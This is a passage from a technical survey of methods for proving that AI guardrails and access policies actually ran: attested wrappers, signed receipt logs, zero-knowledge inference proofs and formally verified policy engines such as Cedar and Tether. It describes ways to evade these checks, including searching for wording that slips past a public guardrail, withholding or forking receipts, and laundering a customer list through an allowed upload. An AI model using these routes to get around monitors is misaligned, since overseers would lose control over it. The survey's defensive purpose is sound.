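2. The wrapper starts in a TEE, and the TEE measures it.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent as secret data, which the measurement does not cover.
4. For each request *x*, the agent produces a response *r* under the guardrail's control. The wrapper then obtains a signed report containing its own measurement and *Hash(x, r)*.

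The user computes the expected measurement from the wrapper's source code, hashes her request and the response she received, and compares the results with the report. If everything matches and the signature is genuine, the response passed through the wrapper, and therefore through the guardrail.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on platforms such as Telegram. They ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, and simulated three kinds of tampering. Changing a line of the guardrail's code altered the measurement in all 10 trials. Changing a byte of the report invalidated the signature in all 100 trials, and a changed response no longer matched its hash in all 100. Hashes and signatures should detect these changes, so the tests mainly confirm that the implementation works.

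The guardrails and the agent took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than outside it. Each report added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw. Most of the difference is because the enclave keeps all its software in memory, so it needs a larger machine. A developer whose agent already runs on a large server would probably pay much less extra.

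Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a proof as a proof of safety. One of their guardrails used Llama Guard 3, which had an F1 score of 0.56 on unsafe content. It missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. An unsafe response that it missed would still come with a valid proof. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also search for wording that gets past it. In their example, a financial news agent gives users false advice with a valid proof attached.

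The unmeasured agent may be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave, so Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts from the developer and no executable code. Llama Guard itself ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper called it through another company's API. The report shows which call the wrapper was programmed to make, but the user has to trust that company to run the model named in the call. The report also doesn't show how many earlier attempts were made, so a developer could ask the agent the same question twenty times and pass on whichever approved answer suited them best.

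### What a receipt has to contain

An auditor who arrives six months later needs records of many decisions, including those whose users never asked for a proof. A receipt from the mail gateway might contain:

```
number      1042
time        2026-03-10 14:05:09 UTC
policy      hash of the rule file
engine      hash of the policy engine's build and settings
state       hash of the staff list in use
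input       H(random value || request)
outcome     deny
signature   over all the lines above
```

The policy line holds a hash because two files can have the same version label. The engine line would have distinguished the two engine versions that treated an empty address list differently. The random value protects short requests from being guessed, as it does short policies. An auditor who obtains the files and the request can check them against these hashes and recompute the decision.

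*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, that issues such receipts. Its engine computes the policy hash from the same bytes that it evaluates, so the program calling the engine cannot attach a strict policy's hash to a decision made under a lax one. That protection disappears if somebody replaces the engine. A signature shows only that the holder of a key signed a statement, and a compromised engine can sign a false one. To show that the policy code ran correctly, an operator needs either a measured engine, as in Proof-of-Guardrail, or a mathematical proof of the computation.

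The auditor also has to get the operator's public key from somewhere other than the receipt. Otherwise anyone could write a receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose that key.

### Chains and trees of receipts

A signature on each receipt does not stop the operator from rewriting an old one and signing it again. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling agents through signed mandates, includes the previous hash in each new one:

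```
c(n) = H( c(n−1) || receipt n )
```

Changing receipt 2 changes *c(2)* and every later value. An operator could recompute them all, so it has to give the latest value to an outsider from time to time. *Mandato* uses an outside service to timestamp these checkpoints. If the service is a qualified provider under EU law, courts presume that the checkpoints are intact.

To check one receipt against a chain, an auditor needs all the later ones up to the next checkpoint. The Merkle tree behind a transparency log needs far less. Suppose the log has grown from three receipts to four, with hashes *h1* to *h4*:

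```
a  = H(h1 || h2)
R3 = H(a || h3)                 root after three receipts
R4 = H(a || H(h3 || h4))        root after four receipts
```

As in Microsoft's log, a few hashes are enough to show a customer that the log contains her receipt. For receipt 2, this inclusion proof consists of *h1* and *H(h3 || h4)*.

An auditor who saved *R3* on Monday wants to check on Wednesday that nobody has altered the first three receipts. The operator sends a consistency proof consisting of *a*, *h3* and *h4*. The auditor checks that *a* and *h3* give *R3*, and that all three values give *R4*. If the operator had rewritten receipt 2 after Monday, *a* would be different, and no set of values would pass both checks.

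Both kinds of proof stay short as the log grows. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events was only 3 kilobytes.

### When a receipt counts as stored

The gateway has to write the receipt and wait for the storage system to confirm the write before it sends the message. If it sent the message first, a power failure before the receipt was written would leave no record of the message. It has to wait for confirmation because an operating system normally holds new data in memory for a while before writing it to disk.

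Beshane's prototype lets the operator choose whether to wait for the disk, and each receipt has a field that records the choice. Waiting slows decisions considerably. On an Apple M4 Pro computer with four threads, evaluating the policy took about 1 microsecond. Creating and signing a receipt without waiting for the disk raised the median time to 142 microseconds, at about 27,000 decisions a second. Waiting for the disk raised it to 16 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 242 a second. Extra threads did not raise that rate, because the engine numbers and stores receipts one at a time.

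A mail server that decides 50 requests a second needs far fewer than 242 a second, and nobody would notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. A filter that handles thousands of chatbot messages a second would have to store receipts in groups or keep several separately numbered logs. These figures come from one machine applying one simple policy, so results on other hardware could be quite different.

If a write fails, the engine stops instead of skipping a number. When it restarts, it discards an incomplete last record but refuses to open a log that has a gap or a damaged record. It would not detect that somebody had replaced the whole log with an older, valid copy. A customer with a receipt issued after that copy was made could expose the replacement by asking the operator for the matching entry.

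### A draft format for AI receipts

Receipts are more useful if any auditor's software can read them. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common receipt format for AI services that run in a TEE. The service signs one receipt for each request a model processes. Each receipt has 16 required fields, including hashes of the model, the request, the response and the hardware's attestation document.

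The format is weakest on declared policies. Its policy field is text the operator chooses, such as "policy-2026.02", and a verifier cannot confirm it. An operator could put a policy hash there, but a verifier would trust it only after examining the attested program that fills in the field. The sequence number starts again whenever the service restarts, and a verifier is not allowed to reject a receipt just because an earlier number is missing. The attestation document usually dates from when the service started, so it does not show that the machine processed a given request at the stated time. The hashes of the request and response do not prove that the model produced the response from the request.

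Tsyrulnikov acknowledges these limits and classifies every field by how far a verifier can confirm it. He leaves completeness to other mechanisms, such as a log to which the service must submit every receipt.

AIR is still a draft, not a standard. Tsyrulnikov submitted the second revision to the IETF on 5 July 2026, and it expires on 6 January 2027. His company's software can fully check a receipt against the hardware only for AWS Nitro Enclaves. Individuals have submitted several other receipt drafts to the IETF, including *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), so an organisation that adopts a format now may have to change it later.

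### Decisions that leave no receipt

Even a perfect receipt for one message gives no evidence about another message that produced no receipt. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs of agents' actions, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, but *Mandato* says an auditor can verify completeness from the log and its checkpoints. This can be true only of receipts the gateway created and included in a checkpoint.

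*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that signatures, chains and checkpoints cannot show that a log is complete. Two agents could have identical logs even if one sent only the logged messages and the other also sent a forbidden message that nobody recorded. Every check would pass in both cases, so an auditor could not use them to tell the cases apart. The paper also cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in agents' logs. A hash chain kept by the software that ran the agent exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

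Sequence numbers can reveal that somebody removed entries after an honest recorder wrote them. An auditor who finds receipts 1041, 1042 and 1044 can demand 1043. *HANSARD* (2026), an architecture for investigating failures of AI agents, places recorders at five points, including calls to the model, calls to tools and messages between agents. Each recorder numbers its own entries and keeps its signing key in a TEE. A missing number reveals an omission, but only on channels that have a recorder.

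An operator can also withhold the most recent receipts. If the latest is number 1050 and the operator shows an auditor only those up to 1044, the auditor sees no gap. The recorder can prevent this by publishing its latest number at fixed times, even when nothing has happened. An operator with two engines and one key could also issue two receipts numbered 1043 and show them to different people. Customers can catch this only by comparing the log roots they receive.

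A stronger remedy is to make the action impossible without a stored receipt. Suppose the outgoing mail server accepts messages only from the gateway, and the gateway releases each message only after its receipt is on disk. *Proof of Execution* (2026) shows that a record is complete if only the recorded path has the credentials needed to act. For the email agent, this means only the gateway has the mail server's password and the network blocks connections to every other mail server. The company still has to show that nobody has copied the password or opened another connection, so it again faces the problem of finding unlisted routes.

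*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) applies the same principle to actions such as deploying software or prescribing medicine. The agent has no authority to carry out these actions. It collects signed evidence from independent services, each confirming one fact, and presents it to a hub that blocks actions by default. A completed action produces a signed receipt, which the rule for a later action can require. If sending a contract required the receipt for a manager's approval, skipping the approval would leave a gap in the log and also prevent the contract from being sent. The scheme covers only actions that somebody has classed as high-risk.

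Evidence can also come from the service that receives an agent's request. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), that service signs the receipt, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's operator creating one. The operator of the log that stores the receipts could still leave some out when the owner asks for them. Sending each receipt to several independent logs solves this unless all their operators collude. But the scheme requires recipients to cooperate, and a stranger whose mail server receives a leaked contract has no reason to issue a receipt.

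### Proofs without trusted hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs, which Kroll and colleagues proposed for public decisions, remove the need to trust either a chip or the operator's engine. For a policy that the operator keeps secret, the proof establishes the following:

```
public:   commitment c, request x, outcome y
secret:   policy P, random value s
proved:   H(s || P) = c   and   P(x) = y
```

To produce such a proof, the operator has to express the rule as equations. Suppose a message has two recipients. Let *b1* be 1 if the first recipient's domain is example.org and 0 otherwise, let *b2* be the same for the other recipient, and let *y* be 1 for "allow":

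```
b1 × (1 − b1) = 0      b1 is 0 or 1
b2 × (1 − b2) = 0      b2 is 0 or 1
y = b1 × b2            allow only if both are 1
```

Other equations connect *b1* and *b2* to the characters of each address. The operator commits to all the values, and the checker tests a random combination of the equations. If any equation is false, the combination will almost certainly fail.

Checking with random tests can also take much less computation than repeating the work. A language model's computation consists largely of multiplying large matrices. To check a claim that *C* is the product of two such matrices *A* and *B*, a verifier can pick a random vector *r* and compare *A(Br)* with *Cr*. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion.

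The equations have to express the rule correctly. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) assumes a trusted chain of programs that translates the policy into algebra. If that chain turned "the domain is example.org" into "the address ends in example.org", an operator could produce a valid proof for a message to notexample.org. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that it also assumes the committed data are genuine. A dishonest gateway could commit to Priya's address, prove that the rule allows that address, and send the message elsewhere.

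### How long the proofs take

Proving simple rules should take little computation, much of it spent hashing the committed policy inside the proof. For *Sable*, a proof system for language models, Solberg (2026) reports 2.8 microseconds for the equations behind each step of the hash function BLAKE3. Each step covers 64 bytes, so a 1-kilobyte policy would take about 45 microseconds, though a complete proof involves other work. Performance claims in this area need checking. Beshane advertised zero-knowledge proofs in an earlier version of RuntimeGuard-AI, but the released prototype did not reproduce the reported performance and contained only a dummy circuit, which Beshane has since removed.

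If a language model applies a written policy, the proof has to cover the model's whole computation. This was impractical for large models until recently. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving GPT-2 Large's computation on 16 tokens (word fragments) took an average of 526 seconds with 32 processor threads. GPT-2 Large is a small model by current standards. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B with the older zkLLM system.

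Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models on a single graphics chip. One is Sable. The other is FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its main figures, and Solberg compares the two systems:

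| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token) |
| Proving speed | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | about 110 tokens a second, in batches of 24 requests |
| Cost relative to running the model | 41 to 50 times | about 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |
| Size of one proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | about 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
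| Time to check | 19 seconds on one processor core | about 21 seconds on one thread |
| Hides the model's weights | no | yes |

Sable also replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic in which every rounding step has one correct result, which removes the rounding differences that can change a verdict from run to run. The operator then has to serve this version of the model, whose most likely next token differs from the original's about 14% of the time. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a general knowledge test. An organisation that used such a version as a safeguard would still have to test it separately, because its verdicts on borderline cases could differ from the original's.

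Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so a provider that keeps its weights secret would leak them after about 20,000 proofs. At 50 decisions a second, that would take less than seven minutes. Solberg therefore intends the current version for auditors of open-weight models.

FlashProve protects the weights but gives weaker guarantees about the reply. By default, a proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Neither mode detects whether someone has cut a reply short, so "Allow, but remove the attachment" could become "Allow". The developers verified the protocol's security in Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

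Even at these speeds, proving every decision would be expensive. Proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs about 6.4 cents. If each email check were that long, a server making 50 decisions a second would need more than 4,600 graphics chips to keep up and would spend about $276,000 a day on proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a faster method that commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a sampled path. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, but a small deviation outside that path could go undetected.

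### Trust and cost compared

| Method | What it shows about one decision | What the verifier must trust | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail in an attested wrapper | The public guardrail code handled this request and response | The TEE and its provider, the wrapper's code, any outside API | 25–38% more time, about 0.1 seconds per report, a larger server |
| Signed and stored receipt | The key holder recorded this outcome under this policy hash | The operator's engine, signing key and storage | About 16 milliseconds in Beshane's test |
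| Proof of a language model's computation | The committed model gives this output for this input | The cryptography, the translation into equations, the checking program | Roughly 40 to 90 times the cost of running the model |

Attested hardware is the practical choice for a large model if the verifier trusts the hardware's provider. Ordinary receipts suit an operator that its auditors trust to run the engine honestly but want to hold to its records. Where neither kind of trust exists, the operator can reduce the cost of proofs by producing them only for a sample. The auditor chooses the sample at random after the operator publishes the root of a log containing a receipt for every decision. If the auditor chose earlier, the operator could correct the chosen receipts before publishing the root. If 1% of the logged outcomes are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.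 At Sable's price, 300 proofs would cost about $19. The sample can include only decisions that are in the log.

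## Can a policy and the program that reads it be proved correct in advance?

A receipt or a zero-knowledge proof is evidence about one past decision. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check rules or programs before they run, and it can cover every possible request. People often speak of a "verified" policy system as if one proof covered everything, but the email service would need three:

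1. The rules have the property the company wants, such as never allowing mail to leave example.org.
2. The policy engine applies any set of rules as the definition of the policy language requires.
3. The program on the server is the one that somebody proved correct.

The policy and the engine that applies it both have to be correct. If a rule is carelessly written, even a perfect engine will follow it and release a contract that should have been withheld. Correct rules are also not enough if the server still runs an engine with a known fault.

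### Turning rules into formulas

Suppose the email company adds an exception that lets the agent reply to any message it receives, and a rule that blocks unapproved contracts:

```
allow if domain == "example.org"
allow if is_reply
deny  if has_contract and not approved
```

The engineer who wrote the exception assumed that only colleagues write to the agent. The engine lets a message through if at least one "allow" rule applies and no "deny" rule does, so the whole policy is equivalent to one formula (∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not"):

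```
Allowed = (domain = "example.org" ∨ is_reply)
          ∧ ¬(has_contract ∧ ¬approved)
```

To find out whether mail can leave the company, the engineer asks whether any values make the following true:

```
Allowed ∧ domain ≠ "example.org"
```

An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that searches for such values in formulas about text, numbers and true-or-false facts. Here it would find a counterexample:

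```
domain = "rival.com"   is_reply = true   has_contract = false   approved = false
```

Anyone who writes to the agent can therefore get a reply. The solver could equally have found a reply with an approved contract attached. If the engineer deletes the exception, the formula requires the domain both to be example.org and not to be. The solver then reports that no values satisfy the formula (it is "unsatisfiable"), which proves the property for every possible message. A test suite with a million outside addresses could have missed the fault if none of its messages was a reply.

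The same method compares two versions of a policy. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how the solver looks for a request that the first version allows and the second does not, and then for the reverse. If neither exists, the versions are equivalent. A company that permits immediate hot swaps only for stricter rules could run just one of these searches, to check that the new version allows nothing the old one refused.

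### Zelkova and Amazon's permissions

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has used a tool called Zelkova to apply this method to its customers' permissions since at least 2018. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues illustrate the method in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* with the files for a university course. One policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Another lets everybody read the whole folder but denies students the answers. Zelkova proves that the second policy allows everything the first does. The reverse is false, because the second also lets any outsider who isn't listed as a student read the answers.

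Customers can state the property they want as another policy, which sets an upper or lower limit on what the real one may allow. Wildcards in names make the problem very hard in the worst case, but Zelkova answered 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds. AWS ran it many millions of times a day in 2018, and *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that it now runs a billion times a day.

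Torlak describes Zelkova as sound but not complete. This means it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't, but it can report a violation that isn't real.

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, while AWS often combines several to make a decision. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user role in one account asks to read photos stored in another. The policy on the photos trusts the first account as a whole, and a policy in that account passes the permission on to the role. AWS allows the request. But an analysis of the photos' policy alone would conclude that it refuses the role, because the policy doesn't name that role.

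Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled how the AWS engine combines policies. The model agreed with the engine on all of about 1,500 test cases. The tests also exposed two situations that AWS's documentation had not captured, so a customer who reasoned correctly from it could have reached the wrong answer. The new analyser handles about two million requests a week. Nobody has proved that the model matches the engine, so the analyser's conclusions depend on those tests as well as on logic.

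### Analysing Cedar policies

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. According to *Cedar* (2024), its designers chose its features so that it can be translated exactly into logic, which makes sound and complete analysis possible.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how such analysis can catch a mistake in a seemingly harmless rewrite. A photo-sharing service has one long rule that lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into three: owners may view their photos, everybody may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The analysis tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because the ban on private files also stops owners from viewing their own. If the developer turns the ban into an exception to the second rule, the tool proves the new version equivalent to the original.

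A fault in the translation could make such a proof worthless, so Torlak wrote the translator in Lean and proved it correct. The proof still assumes that the solver works. Torlak then built five analyses on top of the translator. Two check whether a policy denies every request or allows every request. The other three compare two policies, checking whether they are equivalent, whether they have no allowed request in common, and whether one allows every request the other allows. Writing and proving all five took one working day. A demonstration tool found redundant or ineffective rules in three of eight sample applications, typically solving each query in under 40 milliseconds.

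AWS later rewrote the analyses in Rust, an ordinary programming language, for its production service. AWS runs random tests every day to compare the Rust version with the proved one.

### Proofs and random tests of Cedar's engine

AWS built Cedar's policy engine in the same two-part way. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team wrote a short model of the engine in Lean to serve as the definition of the Cedar language. The model had 1,673 lines, and the production Rust code had 15,693. Among other things, the team proved that the model refuses a request unless some rule permits it, that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, and that the order of the rules makes no difference.

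The hardest proof concerned the validator, which checks rules before anyone uses them. The Cedar engine ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. Suppose the email company writes a "forbid" rule for messages where "has_contract" is true, but misspells "has_contract". Without validation, the engine would skip the rule and let the contracts through. The team proved that a rule the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as reading a field that doesn't exist, provided that requests have the declared form.

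These proofs apply to the Lean model. To check that the Rust engine matches the model, the team uses differential random testing: they generate millions of random policies and requests, give them to both programs, and investigate any difference in their results. The team also tests some properties of the Rust code directly, such as whether printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. Each test runs for six hours a day.

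| Method | Bugs | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and its proofs | 4 | All in the validator, including one that could make it run forever |
| Comparing the model with the Rust code | 10 | 6 in deciding requests, 4 in the validator |
| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 | 6 in the parser, 2 in the formatter, 3 in the validator |
| Missed by the random tests | 9 | Mostly in parsers and programming interfaces, and 2 each in the evaluator and validator |

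Several disagreements came from details that an ordinary reader would not think to specify. For example, the model and the engine measured string length differently, and the team eventually dropped that feature. Sometimes the model was wrong, as when it rejected a valid internet address, so the tests checked the model as well as the engine.

The two methods also missed different bugs. Random tests did not find the endless loop, because the input that triggers it is extremely rare. Proofs could not reveal faults in the parser, which turns a policy's text into a form the engine can use, because the team had no model of it. One of the nine missed bugs was in the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group, where a mistake could plausibly cause a wrong decision.

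Running the proved model would remove the need for comparison. The team decided against this because few programmers know Lean, it lacks useful libraries, and the C code it generates is hard to debug. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) instead generates C code from a specification, along with a proof that the two correspond. It concedes that this, like Cedar's approach, shifts trust elsewhere but does not eliminate it.

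### Rego without a comparable proof

Proving an engine correct requires an exact definition of what it should do. *Policy Language*, from Open Policy Agent (OPA), describes OPA's language, Rego, through explanations and examples, which people can follow but a proof checker cannot use. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* classes OPA among the systems whose users have to trust the engine. If two people disagree about what an unusual rule means, they can run it to see what the engine does, but they can't tell from the result whether that is correct.

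Some recent work aims to make Rego policies easier to write. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) uses a language model to turn written requirements into Rego, and *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) also generates executable policies from prose. Both cite earlier research that found writing policies by hand slow, costly and prone to error. Running the generated rules on sample requests is a useful test of the rules and the engine together, but it covers only the requests chosen.

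### Tether and rules with a memory

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can fail to block a leak that takes several steps. Suppose the email agent has a command line and may upload a status report, but not the customer list, to an outside website. It uploads the report, copies the customer list over the report file, and runs the same upload command again, which now sends the customer list.

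Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor from Google DeepMind that keeps track of where data has gone. Every file has a confidentiality label: Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. The agent's context, meaning everything it has read so far, has a label too. In simplified form, each action changes the labels as follows:

```
read(a)      context    = higher of (context, label of a)
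write(b)     label of b = higher of (label of b, context)
copy(a, b)   label of b = label of a
```

One rule then allows an upload to an unapproved website only if the file and the agent's context are both Public. Copying the customer list into the report gives the report a Sensitive label, so the monitor blocks the second upload. The monitor would still block it if the list first passed through ten temporary files.

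A command's text doesn't reliably show what the command does, because a short command may start a long script. Tether therefore runs the command on a temporary copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds back its network requests. It translates these records into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows every action, Tether saves the changes and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

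Tether's developers wrote a policy of 24 rules and proved that it preserves seven invariants, properties that stay true after every step:

| Invariant | What the policy guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | If the agent starts without Secret data, none ever enters its context |
| No tainted escalation | The agent can't gain extra privileges after reading Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data |
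| System integrity | The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exemptions |
| No tainted protected edits | After reading such data, it can't change any protected file except caches |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on local machines, and Sensitive data reaches only those and the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | Nothing goes to a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | Where a task has a list of approved hosts, the agent can contact only those, local machines and the application's services |

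The theorem covers runs of any length. Let *exec* be the state that results from carrying out a sequence of actions:

```
for every starting state S0
and every finite sequence a1, ..., an that the policy allows:
    all seven invariants hold on the way to exec(S0, a1, ..., an)
```

The proof is by induction, like the argument for Parma, but Lean has checked it. A language model helps write such proofs, and nobody has to trust it because Lean rejects invalid proofs. If a property is false, the language model instead looks for a sequence of actions that violates it. The monitor runs the same Lean definitions that the proofs are about, so Tether needs no separate Rust engine to compare with a formal model.

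Sistla and colleagues replayed recordings of coding agents from two test suites, some of which contained a hidden attack. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
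| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The comparison includes only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, so it leaves out those with background programs or database queries, which Tether can block but not yet follow in detail. Sistla and colleagues judge that 28.2% of runs in one suite and 22.1% in the other require an understanding of content. For instance, an agent that puts malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit breaks none of the seven invariants. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by trying it on recordings from the test suites, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

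A false alarm rate of 4.7% could still be a problem. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, 10,000 runs would produce 10 correct blocks and about 470 wrong ones. Of the 74 runs wrongly blocked in the test, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not requested, which some operators would want to stop anyway. Another 17 involved reading confidential files, often because the agent had searched every file on the machine.

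The theorem starts from the list of abstract actions, but nobody has proved that the tracer produces the right list. If the tracer missed a copy, the report would keep its Public label and the customer list could leak, even though the theorem is true. The developers therefore tested the tracer with random sequences of file operations and with an AI agent told to evade it. These tests exposed gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name. Over three versions, the agent's success rate on ten tasks fell from 40% to zero.

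### From proved source code to the running program

Correctness proofs are usually about source code, which a compiler turns into the binary that the server runs. A quote from measured boot or a report from a TEE can contain the binary's hash, but an auditor can't tell from the hash which source code the binary was compiled from.

A reproducible build, which Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues used for their firmware, lets a customer compile the source code herself and compare the hashes. Two people who compile the same source code often get different bytes, because the compiler may insert the date or a directory name, or process files in a different order. To prevent this, developers set a fixed date and directory name, sort the files, and publish the exact versions of the compiler and libraries. Customers without time to repeat a build can rely on several independent groups to do it and publish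 their results.

The alternative is a signed build record, in which the service that compiles the program states what went in and what came out:

```
source      hash of the policy engine's source code
tools       hashes of the compiler and libraries
steps       hash of the build script
output      hash of the finished program
signature   by the build service
```

The auditor looks up the attested hash under "output" and finds the source code the engine was built from. This method is easier to introduce because the build doesn't have to be reproducible, but she has to trust the build service. An intruder who controlled the service could add a back door to the engine and sign a record naming the clean source code. If the build is also reproducible, anyone who repeats it will see that the hashes don't match.

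Neither method shows that the compiler is correct. If everyone uses the same faulty compiler, they will produce the same faulty program and their hashes will match. *PBLean* (2026) points out that the small core of Lean that checks proofs does not verify Lean's own compiled code, and Tether's developers list the compiler among the parts they trust. A verified compiler comes with a proof that the binary behaves as the source code requires. The best-known example is CompCert, which compiles C. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that AI coding agents working in parallel helped move CompCert to Lean in six weeks, which suggests that such work is coming to require much less effort.

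An auditor also needs to know which source code the proof covered. If she rebuilds Cedar's production engine, she builds it from Rust code that the team has tested against the proved model but has not proved correct.

### Wrong properties and wrong assumptions

All three proofs can be valid and the company can still fail to get what it wanted. A policy that refuses every message satisfies the property "no mail leaves example.org", so the company also needs to state which messages the policy must allow. Even a common word can be defined in more than one way. Customers can use Zelkova to check whether a policy allows "public" access, but D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, explain that the answer depends partly on whether the number of internet addresses with access exceeds a threshold. A policy that allows slightly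 fewer addresses than the threshold could pass that part of the test and still admit a great many machines.

*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) uses a solver to check prohibitions that somebody has extracted from a written policy. A prohibition can be too broad, forbidding something that the full policy grants, or vacuous, never forbidding anything. A vacuous prohibition would pass a check for excessive breadth alone, because it can't conflict with any permission.

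The proof also depends on how the formula represents the outside world. Suppose partners@example.org is a mailing list that forwards messages to other companies. A contract sent to it leaves the company, even though the address is at example.org. In the earlier example, an engineer could have added the assumption that only colleagues write to the agent. The solver would then have accepted the exception for replies, but the proof would have been correct only under that assumption, which any stranger could make false by writing to the agent.

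Code around the engine can also undermine the result. If the mail gateway leaves blind-copy recipients out of the request it sends to the engine, the engine will correctly approve a message to Priya that also goes to a stranger. Several of the Kata faults were in such surrounding code.

### Translating prose into formal rules

Somebody still has to turn the written policy into rules and properties. Language models can do this quickly, but they can produce rules that look right and grant access nobody intended. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, try to fix the meaning of the requirements before a model writes the final policy. The system works in three stages:

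1. A model proposes the vocabulary, such as the types of user and the facts about them, and then a small formal condition for each requirement. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece.
2. A program combines the approved pieces into "floors", which are requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow.
3. A model writes the policy, and Cedar's solver-based tools check it against these limits. If the check fails, the model gets the counterexample and tries again, but it can't change the limits.

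The floors rule out a policy that passes by refusing everything. On 200 cases with a reference policy, AutoCedar's version was equivalent to the reference in 178 (89.0%), compared with 132 (66.0%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. In a second test, Vatsa and colleagues used requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of 316 requests, and its policy decided 268 of those correctly. With direct generation, the vocabulary could express 253 requests, and the policy decided 109 of those correctly.

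AutoCedar therefore decided about 85% of all the requests correctly, and direct generation about 34%. Almost all of AutoCedar's remaining failures in that test were requests its vocabulary could not express, and checking the policy further with a solver can't fix those failures.

A mistake in the vocabulary can also pass every later check. In one example, a musician wants members of her band to be able to download her new album. If the vocabulary records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download it. The vocabulary must connect each album to a band and each band to its members. The solver can't detect the error, because the limits it checks against use the same vocabulary.

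Other projects check the translation against the original sentence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests whether every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement. It then has a model that hasn't seen the original sentence describe each rule in plain language, and compares that description with the original. The model might describe the faulty email rule as "allow if the address ends in example.org", and a careful reader would notice that this also allows addresses at notexample.org.

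*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) restricts the model to filling in a fixed template, from which an ordinary program writes the policy. This prevents errors of form, but the model can still fill in the template incorrectly. The paper's evaluation checks whether each rule matches its source sentence, whereas most evaluations require an exact match with one person's translation. Exact matching can penalise a correct rule that the person would have written differently, and reward one that repeats the person's mistake. Accuracy figures that rely on a single reference, including AutoCedar's 89.0%, share part of this weakness, although AutoCedar's test accepts any policy that allows the same requests.

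## What can monitoring, replay and test requests reveal?

A proof about a program stays valid even if a flag routes traffic around that program, so an operator also needs evidence from the running system. A monitor checks actions as they happen, a replay re-evaluates logged decisions afterwards, and test requests show whether a safeguard responds when it should.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

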